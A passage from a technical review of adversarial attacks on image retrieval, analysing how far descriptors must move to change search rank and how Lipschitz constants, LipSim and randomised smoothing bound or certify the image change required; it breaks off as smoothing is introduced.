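The values below are for moving an item from rank 100 to rank 10. The last column uses a result of Furon's that the next part explains.

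| ℓ | Typical δ | log(k_x/k_t)/ℓ | δ that succeeds in 90% of neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.027 |

The size of the collection cancels out only because the ranks are fixed. If the collection grows tenfold and an item stays at the same distance from the query, its rank number becomes about ten times larger, so more items are ahead of it.

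The formula also relies on the power law, which describes F only near the query. An attack that starts from an unrelated picture, like the flower that Tolias and colleagues turned into a query for a building, may begin hundreds of millions of places down the ranking. We have no reason to expect the same ℓ to hold that far from the query. The exact expression 1 − t/D still applies, but using it requires measuring the distances.

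### Is the typical move enough?

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues had already argued in a 2017 conference paper, which has the same title as the 2016 report, that the required noise shrinks as the dimension rises. The formula for the typical move comes from their later paper, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020). According to Furon, under that paper's theorem any move slightly larger than the typical one is certain to succeed once the collection is large enough. Furon, who co-authored the paper, disagrees because the distances t and D depend on where the items happen to fall, so δ varies from one neighbourhood to the next, and a larger collection doesn't remove the variation.

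To see why, fix the distance D of the item in place k_x. There are k_x − 1 items closer to the query. For each of them, compute F at its distance and divide by F(D). The results are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item in place k_t has the k_t-th smallest of these numbers, and the k_t-th smallest of k_x − 1 such numbers follows a standard distribution called Beta(k_t, k_x − k_t). Close to the query this number is also (t/D)^ℓ. So as the collection grows, δ approaches the random quantity

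1 − B^(1/ℓ), with B distributed as Beta(k_t, k_x − k_t).

The collection size n appears nowhere in this limit. The mean of B is k_t/k_x, and putting the mean in place of B gives back the typical move. (A line in Furon's appendix gives the mean as (k_x − k_t)/k_x. That is the mean of 1 − B, which an earlier version of the proof called B.)

The typical move succeeds whenever B is at least k_t/k_x. With k_x = 100 and k_t = 10, this happens in about 46% of neighbourhoods, regardless of ℓ. To succeed 90% of the time, an attacker must increase δ from 0.37 to 0.42 at ℓ = 5, and from 0.074 to 0.088 at ℓ = 30.

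The gap between the typical move and the move needed for 90% success is wider when the target is first place, because success then depends on the position of a single competing item. The typical move from rank 100 to rank 1 succeeds only 37% of the time. At ℓ = 30, this move is 0.14, while 90% success requires 0.20. The gap nearly closes at large ranks. At the same ℓ, the typical move from rank 1,000 to rank 100 is 0.074, and 0.078 is enough for 90% success.

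I would not call the 2020 formula wrong on this evidence, and the 2016 report suggests how the two results fit together.

Amsaleg and colleagues define rank "by expectation": an item has rank k if k items would be expected to lie within its distance. Under that definition, t is a fixed number, and any move beyond the typical one succeeds. The 2016 report notes that its theorem describes a tendency in ever larger samples and guarantees nothing about a given test point in a fixed collection. A search engine ranks the items it holds, so Furon's distribution is the one to use for calculating the chance that an attack works.

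Denti and colleagues reached the same distribution independently, from a different starting point. They assumed that items fall at random with constant density and derived the law for the ratio of any two neighbour distances. Under that assumption it holds exactly and not only in the limit. Their result also fills a small hole in Furon's, who found no closed formula for the average δ in the general case. Their expression for the moments of the ratio gives

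average δ = 1 − Γ(k_t + 1/ℓ) Γ(k_x) / (Γ(k_t) Γ(k_x + 1/ℓ)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In the worked case the average is 0.374 at ℓ = 5 and 0.075 at ℓ = 30, barely above the typical values.

### Moving the query, or moving away

If the attacker alters the query instead of an item, two rankings matter. One is the query's place among the target item's neighbours. Furon's law applies to this ranking in the same form, but ℓ now describes the distances around the target.

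The other is the target's place among the query's own neighbours, which is what a search engine displays. This is harder to analyse because every distance changes when the query moves. The 2016 theorem deals with it for a target that starts at rank k and has to become the nearest neighbour. It gives a sufficient relative move of slightly more than

1 − (2k)^(−2/ℓ),

provided that this is below one half. The proof covers the ball around the moved query with two other balls, one around its old position and one around the target, and allows each of them half of the permitted probability. This is where the 2 in 2k comes from. The price is a loose bound. For k = 100 and ℓ = 30 it comes to 0.30, about twice the 0.14 that an item typically needs to reach first place when the query stays still.

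Amsaleg and colleagues tested the bound on random Gaussian data with between 10,000 and a billion points and up to 1,000 dimensions, moving each query until its thousandth-nearest neighbour became its nearest. The average move shrank as the number of dimensions or points increased. It was mostly below the bound up to about 100 dimensions. Above that, the collections were too small for the theorem to hold, and a move of the predicted size did not make the target the nearest neighbour. On a billion SIFT descriptors, with the hundredth-nearest neighbour as the target, only 22 of 10,000 queries needed a move larger than the bound.

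An attacker may also want to push an item down the ranking, from k_x to a larger k_t. Furon's limit for the relative move δ is then B^(−1/ℓ) − 1, with B distributed as Beta(k_x, k_t − k_x). Going from rank 10 to rank 100 typically takes a δ of about 0.58 at ℓ = 5 and 0.08 at ℓ = 30. These figures don't apply to evading copy detection, because a copy starts much closer to its original than any unrelated picture does and has to cross that whole gap before its rank changes.

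### Furon's test on six collections

Furon compared the predicted distribution with real distances in six collections. Four of them hold a billion points each. BigANN contains SIFT descriptors, DEEP contains network features from web images, and MSSPACEV and MSTuring contain vectors for web-search queries and documents. The other two, CIFAR and ImageNet, are much smaller and contain features from image classifiers.

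Each query has its own ℓ, so the raw values of δ can't go into one histogram. Furon estimated ℓ for each query with the Hill estimator and rescaled its δ to the value it would have had at ℓ = 10, by raising 1 − δ to the power ℓ̂/10. If the theory is right, the rescaled values from all the queries should follow a single known curve.

The power law mostly held in a test from rank 1,000 to rank 1. The curves for CIFAR and ImageNet were shifted by about 0.03, and the others showed only slight differences in shape. The test is less demanding than it looks because the estimate of ℓ and the value of δ come from the same list of distances. It checks whether a power law describes real neighbourhoods, not whether δ could have been predicted beforehand. Only three of the six collections hold deep image descriptors, and all of them predate encoders such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

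Furon gives three causes for the remaining errors, one of which is slow convergence to the limit. A small offset remains even with a million points, and shrinking the billion-point collections by a factor of 10 or 100 showed the same effect.

The rescaled values also do not follow the curve closely at low dimensions, because the Hill estimates are too noisy below about ℓ = 10. Many DEEP queries are in this range, which may explain why large values of δ were more common in DEEP than predicted.

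The theory fails most seriously when there are near-duplicates. It assumes that all the distances come from one distribution, but a query's nearest neighbours may be a few true matches followed by many unrelated items. In a neighbourhood of 100 with ℓ = 30, placing one near-copy of the query at half the distance of the hundredth item lowers the Hill estimate only from 30 to about 25. At that value, the typical move to first place is 0.17, but the actual move is 0.5. Under the theory, a move that large would occur about three times in a million.

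Furon saw this pattern in DEEP, MSSPACEV and MSTuring when the target was first place, with many more values of δ close to 1 than the curve predicts. The curve fitted the same collections well when the target was tenth place, so Furon infers that the matching group usually has fewer than ten members. The distances alone can't confirm this, but it is consistent with what the collections contain, since a web crawl holds many copies of popular pictures. An attacker would therefore find first place hardest to take when the collection contains a good match for the query.

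### Is ℓ really a dimension?

Since Furon's test, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) has criticized estimates of ℓ. It shows that the common estimators give values far below the true dimension when that dimension is high. It also proves that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next if every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. The estimates do increase in the early layers of most networks, so they can't be tracking the true dimension.

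This matters less for search attacks than it might seem. Schulte and Rügamer attribute the rising estimates to the distances to near and far neighbours, which grow by similar amounts, so their ratios approach 1 and the estimate goes up. A ratio close to 1 also makes δ small. An estimate of 30 from the hundred nearest distances may be a poor measure of the data's true dimension, but it still describes how closely those hundred neighbours are packed, which is all the formula for δ needs. The risk is in using an ℓ estimated at one scale, or published for the whole dataset, at a different scale.

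The ratio law is still in use. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) adopts the version from Denti and colleagues. It compares the distance to a neighbour halfway down the list with the distance to the last one, to avoid the noise in the shortest distances.

### Do high-dimensional distances all look alike?

An older argument suggests that even tiny moves should reorder the results of a high-dimensional search. In many random models, the distances to the nearest and farthest items become almost equal as the number of dimensions grows. If the farthest item is at most 1 + a times as far away as the nearest, any item can reach first place with a δ of at most a/(1 + a), or about 1% when a is 0.01.

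Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, study why search with modern descriptors works despite this. They call a search problem unstable if the ratio of the farthest to the nearest distance tends to 1. Earlier theorems show that, for a large enough collection, search is unstable if the relative variance (the variance of the distances divided by the square of their mean) tends to zero, and stable otherwise.

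Stability makes an attack harder when the item starts at the far end of the collection, because its descriptor must then move a substantial distance. It gives much less protection against an item that is already close. The nearest and farthest items can be at very different distances from the query while the distances to the tenth and hundredth neighbours are within 7% of each other, as they typically are at ℓ = 30.

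## What does the Lipschitz constant guarantee about the change to the image?

A Lipschitz constant guarantees that no attack, known or unknown, can succeed with less than a certain ℓ2 change to the image. For a photograph of ordinary size, though, this minimum can be so small that it rules out almost no attacks.

### From descriptor distance to image distance

A number C is a Lipschitz constant of the network f if

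‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ C‖u − v‖₂

for every pair of valid images u and v. With C = 10, two images at an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 have descriptors at most 0.1 apart. Any number larger than C also satisfies the inequality, so Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, reserve the name "the Lipschitz constant" for the smallest one that does. Every valid C gives a true bound, and the smallest gives the strongest.

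The restriction to valid images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, matters for recent descriptors that use attention. Ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unlimited inputs, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. It does have one over a bounded set of inputs, such as the set of valid images.

Applying the definition to the altered image x′ and the source image x, and dividing by C, gives

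‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ / C.

To get a bound that holds before anyone runs an attack, we need the smallest feature distortion that could succeed. By the triangle inequality, as shown earlier, this is D − t = δD, where D is the item's original distance from the query and t is the distance of the item whose rank the attacker wants. Putting δD in place of the feature distortion gives

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ δD/C.

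The proof uses only the descriptor's starting and final values, so it applies whether the attacker follows gradients or guesses, and whatever path the descriptor takes between them.

### Why D belongs in the formula

Furon writes the bound as Δ/C, where Δ is the relative move treated as a random quantity. This omits a factor of D, the original distance. Δ is a fraction of D, whereas C relates distances in pixel values to distances in feature space, so the bound should be DΔ/C.

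The problem appears when a system multiplies every descriptor by 10. The search results, the image change required for an attack and the relative move δ all stay the same, but C becomes ten times larger, so δ/C falls to a tenth of its former value. D also grows tenfold, so δD/C doesn't change.

For descriptors of length 1, D lies between 0 and 2 and the error is modest, but Furon's formula can still overstate the minimum. At D = 0.5, it gives twice the value that the proof supports.

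A similar effect limits what a defender gains from training a network to have a small constant. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that a smaller constant also shrinks the distances between descriptors. The guaranteed minimum change to the image is the distance between descriptors divided by the constant, so it need not grow as the constant falls.

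Furon calls the bound statistical because δ varies between neighbourhoods. At ℓ = 30, moving an item from rank 100 to rank 10 requires a δ of at least about 0.06 in 90% of neighbourhoods. With D = 1 and C = 10, the bound in those neighbourhoods is at least about 0.006. The bound for a particular query is no longer random once t and D have been measured.

### A worked example

Take descriptors of length 1 with D = 1 and C = 10, and let δ be 0.074, the typical move from rank 100 to rank 10 at ℓ = 30. The bound is

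δD/C = 0.074 × 1 / 10 = 0.0074,

on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. One of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file is about 0.0039. Changing four colour values by one step each produces an ℓ2 distortion of √4/255, or 0.0078, which already satisfies the bound. Changing three produces 0.0068, which does not. The inequality thus guarantees that an attacker can't succeed by changing three or fewer values by one step each, and nothing more.

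Because descriptors have unit length, they must stay on the unit sphere, so the shortest sufficient move is 0.084 instead of 0.074. This slightly raises the lower bound on the image change, to 0.0084, or five values changed by one step.

The guarantee soon becomes uninformative as C grows. Any altered image saved in an ordinary file differs from the source by at least one step in one pixel value. With δD = 0.074, the guaranteed minimum change is smaller than that once C exceeds 19.

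At the other extreme, *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presents a descriptor network with a constant of 1. For that network, the bound in this example is 0.074, which an attacker can meet by changing 357 values by one step each. This restricts attacks that alter a few pixels, but 357 is only about 0.2% of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image.

### What happens under a pixel budget?

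Many attacks limit the ℓ∞ norm instead, and the conversion costs a great deal. For an image with n values,

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖x′ − x‖∞,

with equality when every value changes by the same amount. The least possible ℓ∞ distortion is therefore at least δD/(C√n). For a 224 × 224 × 3 image, √n is about 388, and the bound of 0.0074 becomes 0.000019. This is about one two-hundredth of a single step, so every altered image file satisfies it.

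The bound shrinks this much because a pixel budget lets the attacker change all the values at once. At ε = 4/255, the ℓ2 distortion can reach 6.1, more than 800 times the minimum of 0.0074. Ruling out an attack within that budget would require C to be below about 0.012. Even ruling out an attack that changes each value by at most one step would require C to be below 0.05.

Some of the loss may come from the conversion itself. Luo and colleagues also define constants that use different norms for the input and the output, and a constant C∞ with

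‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ C∞‖u − v‖∞

gives the bound δD/C∞ directly. C∞ never has to exceed C√n, and it can be much smaller. If a descriptor depended on only one pixel value, the two constants would be equal and the conversion would throw away a factor of 388.

The conversion is exact, however, for a descriptor entry that responds equally to every pixel value. With a derivative of 0.0001 for each of the 150,528 values, C is 0.039 and C∞ is 15, which is 388 times as large. Defining the constant in the right norm therefore can't tighten the bound for a network whose sensitivity is spread across the whole image.

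### Altering the query instead

The guarantee is weaker if the attacker alters the query. When the query moves by m, it gets at most m closer to the target item and at most m farther from the item the target must overtake. The attack can therefore succeed only if 2m ≥ D − t, and the bound on the image change becomes δD/(2C). *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) uses this argument to guarantee that the nearest neighbour of an altered query still belongs to the right class.

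The full halving applies only when the query lies directly between the two items, so that moving towards one means moving away from the other. In general, the query has to reach the plane midway between them. If the two items are a distance s apart, this takes a move of

(D² − t²) / (2s).

With D = 1, t = 0.926 and s = 1, the query must move 0.071, nearly twice the 0.037 that the halved bound gives. Ghazanfari and colleagues derive an equivalent result for unit-length descriptors in the task of deciding which of two images is more like a third.

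The halving does not apply to a system that compares similarity with a fixed threshold, as face verification does. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) considers a search in which every relevant item's similarity to the query is at least m above a threshold and every irrelevant item's is at least m below it. Any change to the query smaller than m/C then leaves every item on the correct side of the threshold.

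### Does an attack at that cost exist?

The inequality rules out attacks that change the image by less than δD/C, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack exists at that size or any other. This distinction appears in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by Szegedy and colleagues, whose attack on classifiers Sabour and colleagues extended. The 2013 paper computes Lipschitz bounds for the layers of AlexNet and points out that small bounds can rule out adversarial images, but large bounds don't imply that such images exist.

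*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains the bound with a graph that also applies to descriptors. The graph shows the descriptor's distance to the query against the size of the change to the image, along any one direction. The curve starts at D and can't fall faster than C per unit of change, so it never drops below a straight line that starts at the same point with slope −C. The bound δD/C is the size of change at which the line reaches t, but the curve may reach t only at a much larger change, or never.

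A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest distortion that works. If an attack succeeds with an ℓ2 distortion of 6 and the Lipschitz lower bound is 0.0074, that minimum is between 0.0074 and 6. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a smaller valid Lipschitz constant C can raise the lower bound.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives two reasons why the lower bound on the image change may be far too low. The calculated Lipschitz constant C may be well above the smallest valid one, and even the smallest valid one describes only the worst case. Finding a better C fixes only the first problem, because the network may still respond weakly to changes in the direction an attacker needs.

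### When C is only an estimate

An overestimate of C makes the bound weaker but still true, while with an underestimate the bound is no longer guaranteed. If a researcher estimates C at 1 when the smallest valid constant is 10, the formula gives a minimum change of 0.074 in the worked example, although attacks that change the image by as little as 0.0074 may exist.

Sampling tends to err in this dangerous direction by underestimating C. Any pair of images gives a ratio of descriptor distance to image distance, and C has to be at least as large as every such ratio. The largest ratio in a sample is therefore never above the true constant and usually below it. If an attack moves a descriptor farther than the claimed C times the image distortion, the claimed C is too small.

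Weng and colleagues tried to correct for the shortfall with a method called CLEVER. It computes gradients at random points near an image and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the largest gradient anywhere in that area. Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a counterexample.

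The example adds a step before the network that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. Short, steep ramps join the levels, so the function still has a finite Lipschitz constant. If each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, a random pixel value lands on a flat part 80% of the time, and narrower ramps can bring this as close to 100% as needed. The gradient is zero on the flat parts, so CLEVER's estimate can imply that the network barely responds to its input, even though the steep ramps have increased the true Lipschitz constant. The rounding hardly changes the image, and the network is as easy to attack as before.

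*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method samples many perturbed images, so some will probably fall outside a small region with uninformative gradients. It treats rounding steps as a separate case. This makes a bad estimate seem less likely for ordinary networks, but Goodfellow's objection still holds because a guarantee must also cover the points that weren't sampled.

Khan and colleagues describe the robustness of their trained network as empirical because of the same limitation. During training, they penalised the network whenever a randomly perturbed image broke the inequality for a constant of 0.032, but at the end 25% of sampled pairs still broke it on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. For their main classifier, the penalty raised the average ℓ2 distortion that a strong attack needed from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST but left it at 0.194 on CIFAR-10.

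### Local constants

A global constant has to cover the network's most sensitive spot, which may be nowhere near the source image. A local constant C_R only has to satisfy

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ C_R‖x′ − x‖₂

for images x′ within a distance R of the source x. The smallest valid C_R can't exceed the smallest valid global constant and may be far below it.

An attacker who stays inside this ball has to change the image by at least δD/C_R, and one who leaves it has to change the image by more than R. Either way,

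‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ min{R, δD/C_R}.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved the corresponding result for classifiers in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. The local constant C_R guarantees that the image must change by at least δD/C_R if that value is no larger than R, the radius of the ball. Otherwise, it guarantees only a change of at least R.

The following made-up values for one source image, again with δD = 0.074, show the trade-off.

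| Radius R | Constant | δD divided by the constant | Guaranteed least change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.037 | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 2.4 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.0185 | 0.0185 |
| All valid images | 10 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |

Enlarging the ball either raises the smallest valid Lipschitz constant or leaves it unchanged, so the best radius is a compromise. Here, a radius of 0.03 gives a guarantee four times as strong as the global one.

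Hein and Andriushchenko found local constants up to eight times smaller than global ones for networks with one hidden layer. They also note that the ball can leave out images with invalid pixel values, which may lower the constant further. Avant and Morgansen report local bounds several orders of magnitude smaller than a global bound for larger networks, but that global bound is crude, so part of the reduction may come from a more accurate calculation.

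Hein and Andriushchenko expect local Lipschitz constants to help because an ideal classifier's output barely changes within each class and changes sharply only at the boundaries. Descriptors may benefit less because image search needs different vectors for different buildings.

A local Lipschitz constant has to hold throughout the ball, and the Jacobian at the source image is not enough to establish that. On CaffeNet, Sabour and colleagues' full search got much closer to the target than the linear approximation at the source could, so a guarantee based on that one Jacobian could have ruled out attacks that worked.

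## Can the Lipschitz constant be computed, and can it be kept small?

No practical method computes the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of a large image network. The simplest upper bound can be more than a thousand times too large, and searching for the network's most sensitive point gives only a lower bound. Researchers have built descriptors with small known constants, but these descriptors are less accurate than ordinary ones and provably withstand only very small image changes.

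### Multiplying the layers' constants

The Lipschitz constant of a composition of two functions is at most the product of their constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never increases the difference between two numbers. The smallest valid constant for a linear or convolutional layer is its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For a network made of these layers and ReLUs, the product of the layers' largest singular values is therefore a valid C.

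This product can be far too large even with two layers. Suppose the first layer multiplies one entry of its input by 10 and the other by 0.1, a ReLU follows, and the second layer multiplies the same entries by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a largest singular value of 10, so the product is 100. But each entry is multiplied by 10 once and by 0.1 once, so the network only replaces negative entries with zero. Its true constant is 1, so using 100 makes the guaranteed minimum change to the image a hundred times too small.

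Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain that the product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. In trained networks these directions tend not to align.

Skip connections add to the problem because a block with one outputs x + φ(x), and its constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. If φ has a constant of 1 in each of 40 blocks, the product of these bounds is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. A network reaches this value only if every block doubles the same direction. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use, has a constant of about 1.13 according to Luo and colleagues, so 40 GELUs contribute a factor of 133 to the product.

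The usual way to find a layer's largest singular value is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose until the vector converges to the direction the matrix stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux do this with backpropagation to avoid writing out a convolution's enormous matrix. Power iteration approaches the singular value from below, so if it stops early, the product of the layers' estimates may be slightly too small to be a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

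### Why is the exact value hard to compute?

The Jacobian of a ReLU network depends on which units are active. For two layers it is W₂SW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The smallest valid Lipschitz constant C is the largest singular value of this matrix over all images. The number of possible on-off patterns doubles with each hidden unit, from about a million for 20 units to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ for 4,096 units, the width of CaffeNet's FC7 layer.

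Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. They started from a problem already known to be NP-hard, maximising a sum of squares (h₁ · σ)² + (h₂ · σ)² + … when every entry of σ lies between 0 and 1. They then constructed a two-layer ReLU network whose Lipschitz constant gives the answer. An algorithm that computed every such constant in polynomial time would imply that P = NP. This result concerns the worst case and does not rule out a good bound for a particular network.

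### Tighter upper bounds

Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, finds, for each pair of adjacent layers, the on-off pattern of the ReLUs between them that best lines up the layers' most stretched directions. If those directions are random and each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest, each ReLU layer reduces the bound by a factor of about π, which makes it about a hundred times smaller for a five-layer network. For wide layers, SeqLip has to search for the best pattern by gradient ascent, and if the search misses it, the result may not be an upper bound.

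A semidefinite program can consider all the layers at once. The method LipSDP, which Luo and colleagues describe, uses one fact about the ReLU: the difference between two outputs is always between 0 and 1 times the difference between the inputs. This gives a quadratic inequality for each hidden unit. The program assigns each inequality a non-negative weight and looks for the smallest t for which the weighted inequalities together imply

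‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂² ≤ t‖u − v‖₂².

The square root of t is then a valid C. In the two-layer example, weights of 0.01 and 100 give t = 1, which is the exact answer, whereas the product gave 100. The problem is convex, so the solver can't get stuck in a local minimum.

The program is large because its central matrix has a row and a column for every input value and every hidden unit. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the 150,528 input values alone account for 22.7 billion entries. LipSDP also requires activations that act on one number at a time, which excludes the softmax in attention, where every weight depends on all the scores.

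### Upper and lower estimates side by side

The norm of the Jacobian at any one image is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant C, and searching over images can only raise that bound. The search is hard to guide on a ReLU network because the Jacobian is constant wherever the same units stay active, so its norm has no useful gradient.

Scaman and Virmaux show how much a search can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. They trained a ten-layer network with only two input values, few enough to check a fine grid of inputs. The grid gave an estimate of 17.1. The training points gave 10.0, and simulated annealing, which makes random moves and sometimes accepts a worse one, gave only 5.8. The product of the layers' constants was 19,248.

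A grid is impossible for images. The following values are for small convolutional networks trained on the digits in MNIST.

| Layers | Product of layer constants | SeqLip | Largest value found by annealing | SeqLip divided by annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 15 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 83 |
| 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 | 7,600 |

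With ten layers, the true constant could be anywhere from 108 to about 820,000. The annealing values are probably too low, as they were in the test with two inputs, but an error of the size seen in that test would explain only a small part of the gap. For AlexNet, the product was 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux do not settle whether these figures are close to the true constant.

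An attack also gives a lower bound on C. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines three transformers, with changes of ℓ2 size at most 1. The average cosine distance between the original and altered images rose from 0 to about 0.6. For descriptors of length 1, this is a Euclidean distance of √1.2, or about 1.1, so C must be at least 1.1 for DreamSim. A guarantee based on a global constant therefore can't exceed 0.068 for the move of 0.074 in the earlier example. The true constant may be much larger than 1.1. Unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so a pixel change of size 1 can't give a ratio of feature distortion to input distortion above 2, but a smaller change could.

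### Attention and scaling to unit length

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unlimited. The proof uses an input vector equal to zero. Its dot product with every other vector is zero, so it attends to all of them equally. When this vector moves, those weights shift at a rate that depends on how spread out the other vectors are, and that spread has no limit.

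Take three inputs that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, with all the attention weights set to 1. The first output is the average of the three, which is 0. Its derivative with respect to the first input is

2s²/3 + 1/3,

which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

Because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant is finite, but it depends on how long the vectors inside the network can get. One bound that Luo and colleagues quote grows roughly with the square of the maximum length. For a single layer with 257 vectors and weight matrices that never lengthen a vector, the bound is about 62 when the vectors have length at most 1 and about 5,600 when they have length at most 10.

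Kim and colleagues propose an attention layer that compares vectors by squared distance instead of dot product. The layer has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs if it uses the same weights for both vectors in each comparison. Their bound on this constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of vectors. A defender would have to train a new network to use this layer, since the weights of existing models were trained for dot products.

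The last step of most descriptors, dividing the vector v by its length, has a similar problem. It removes small changes along v and multiplies small changes at right angles to v by 1/‖v‖₂, so the local Lipschitz constant at v is 1/‖v‖₂. For example, moving from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.01) moves the scaled vector by about 0.1, ten times as far. The constant grows without limit as v approaches zero. The vectors (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are 0.002 apart before scaling and 2 apart after it.

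If the network has a constant C₀ before this step, and no valid image gives a vector shorter than m, then C₀/m is a valid constant for the scaled descriptor. Establishing m requires a proof that covers every valid image. It is easier to get a local constant, because changing the image by at most R shortens the vector by at most C₀R. As long as the denominator is positive,

C₀ / (‖v‖₂ − C₀R)

is valid within R of the source image. With C₀ = 1, a vector of length 5 and R = 1, this is 0.25.

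Whitening can also raise the Lipschitz constant, because it divides each direction by its standard deviation, so it multiplies a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100.

### Small compared with what?

Dividing every descriptor by 1,000 makes the Lipschitz constant C 1,000 times smaller but adds no protection, because the distances between descriptors shrink by the same factor. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a lemma that states the guarantee for an altered query in terms of both C and these distances. If the nearest item is closer to the query than every other item by at least s, no change to the query smaller than s/(2C) can alter which item is nearest.

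Fixing every descriptor's length at 1 prevents training from lowering the Lipschitz constant by scaling the descriptors down, but training can still lower it by crowding them into a small part of the sphere. Comparing networks by their certified radii is fairer, because this calculation divides the margin by the constant. A certified radius is the size of image change within which a proof rules out a successful attack.

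Descriptors can be far apart even when C is small. Two 224 × 224 images that differ by 0.25 at every value are 97 apart, so a constant of 0.021 is enough to let their descriptors lie at opposite points of the unit sphere. Keeping C small is difficult when the search has to distinguish images with similar pixel values. If two such images are 5 apart and their descriptors must be 1 apart, C has to be at least 0.2.

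### Layers limited to a constant of 1

Ghazanfari and colleagues built their descriptor network, LipSim, from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, so the product bound for the whole network is also 1. Each layer subtracts a scaled ReLU term from its input, x. With a single weight w and offset b, the layer computes

x − (2/w) · ReLU(wx + b),

which has slope 1 where the ReLU is inactive and −1 where it is active. With many weights, the scaling is chosen to satisfy a matrix inequality like the one in LipSDP, so training needs no solver.

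LipSim has 27 such layers. It first learned to reproduce DreamSim's descriptors on ImageNet and then trained on NIGHT, a set of human judgements about which of two images is more like a third. It shortens descriptors longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves shorter ones unchanged. Unlike dividing every descriptor by its length, this never increases the distance between two descriptors. The certificate requires descriptors of length exactly 1, so the network adds a learned constant vector before shortening them, to make them long enough. Adding this vector may also crowd the descriptors together, because shortening long vectors that share a large common part brings them closer.

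On NIGHT, every original image passed the length check. But an attack of size ε can shorten the vector by up to ε, so a certificate covers all such attacks only if the original vector has length at least 1 + ε or the altered image also passes the length check.

For each judgement, the certified radius is the difference between the two cosine distances, divided by the Euclidean distance between the two candidates' descriptors. With cosine distances of 0.3 and 0.4 and descriptors 0.6 apart, the radius is about 0.17. The table gives the share of judgements that LipSim gets right, and the share that it gets right and that no change of the given ℓ2 size can alter. The training margin is the target gap between the two cosine distances during training.

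| Training margin | Correct on original images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

DreamSim gets 96.2% right on original images, so holding the constant to 1 lowers accuracy by between 11 and 13 percentage points. A radius of 36/255 covers a one-step change to 1,296 values, under 1% of the values in a 224 × 224 image. Even the largest radius in the table is less than a third of the ℓ2 size of a one-step change to every value. The scores at the two larger radii are also weaker than they look, because a rule that always picked the first candidate would be right about half the time if the answers were balanced, and no attack could change its choice.

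LipSim was much more accurate under actual attack than its certificates guarantee. An attack of ℓ2 size 0.5 reduced the accuracy of the first version in the table only from 85.6% to 82.9%, although its certificates cover 11.2% of judgements at size 108/255, or about 0.42. The same attack reduced DreamSim's accuracy to 46.3%. At size 2, DreamSim was right on 0.9% of judgements and LipSim on 72.2%. LipSim's true robustness lies between the certified and attacked scores, since a stronger attack might do more damage.

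### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing gives a known constant to any network with descriptors of limited length. Wu and colleagues use it in RetrievalGuard. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, compute the descriptor, and average over many noisy copies:

g(x) = average of f(x + z), with z drawn from the noise.

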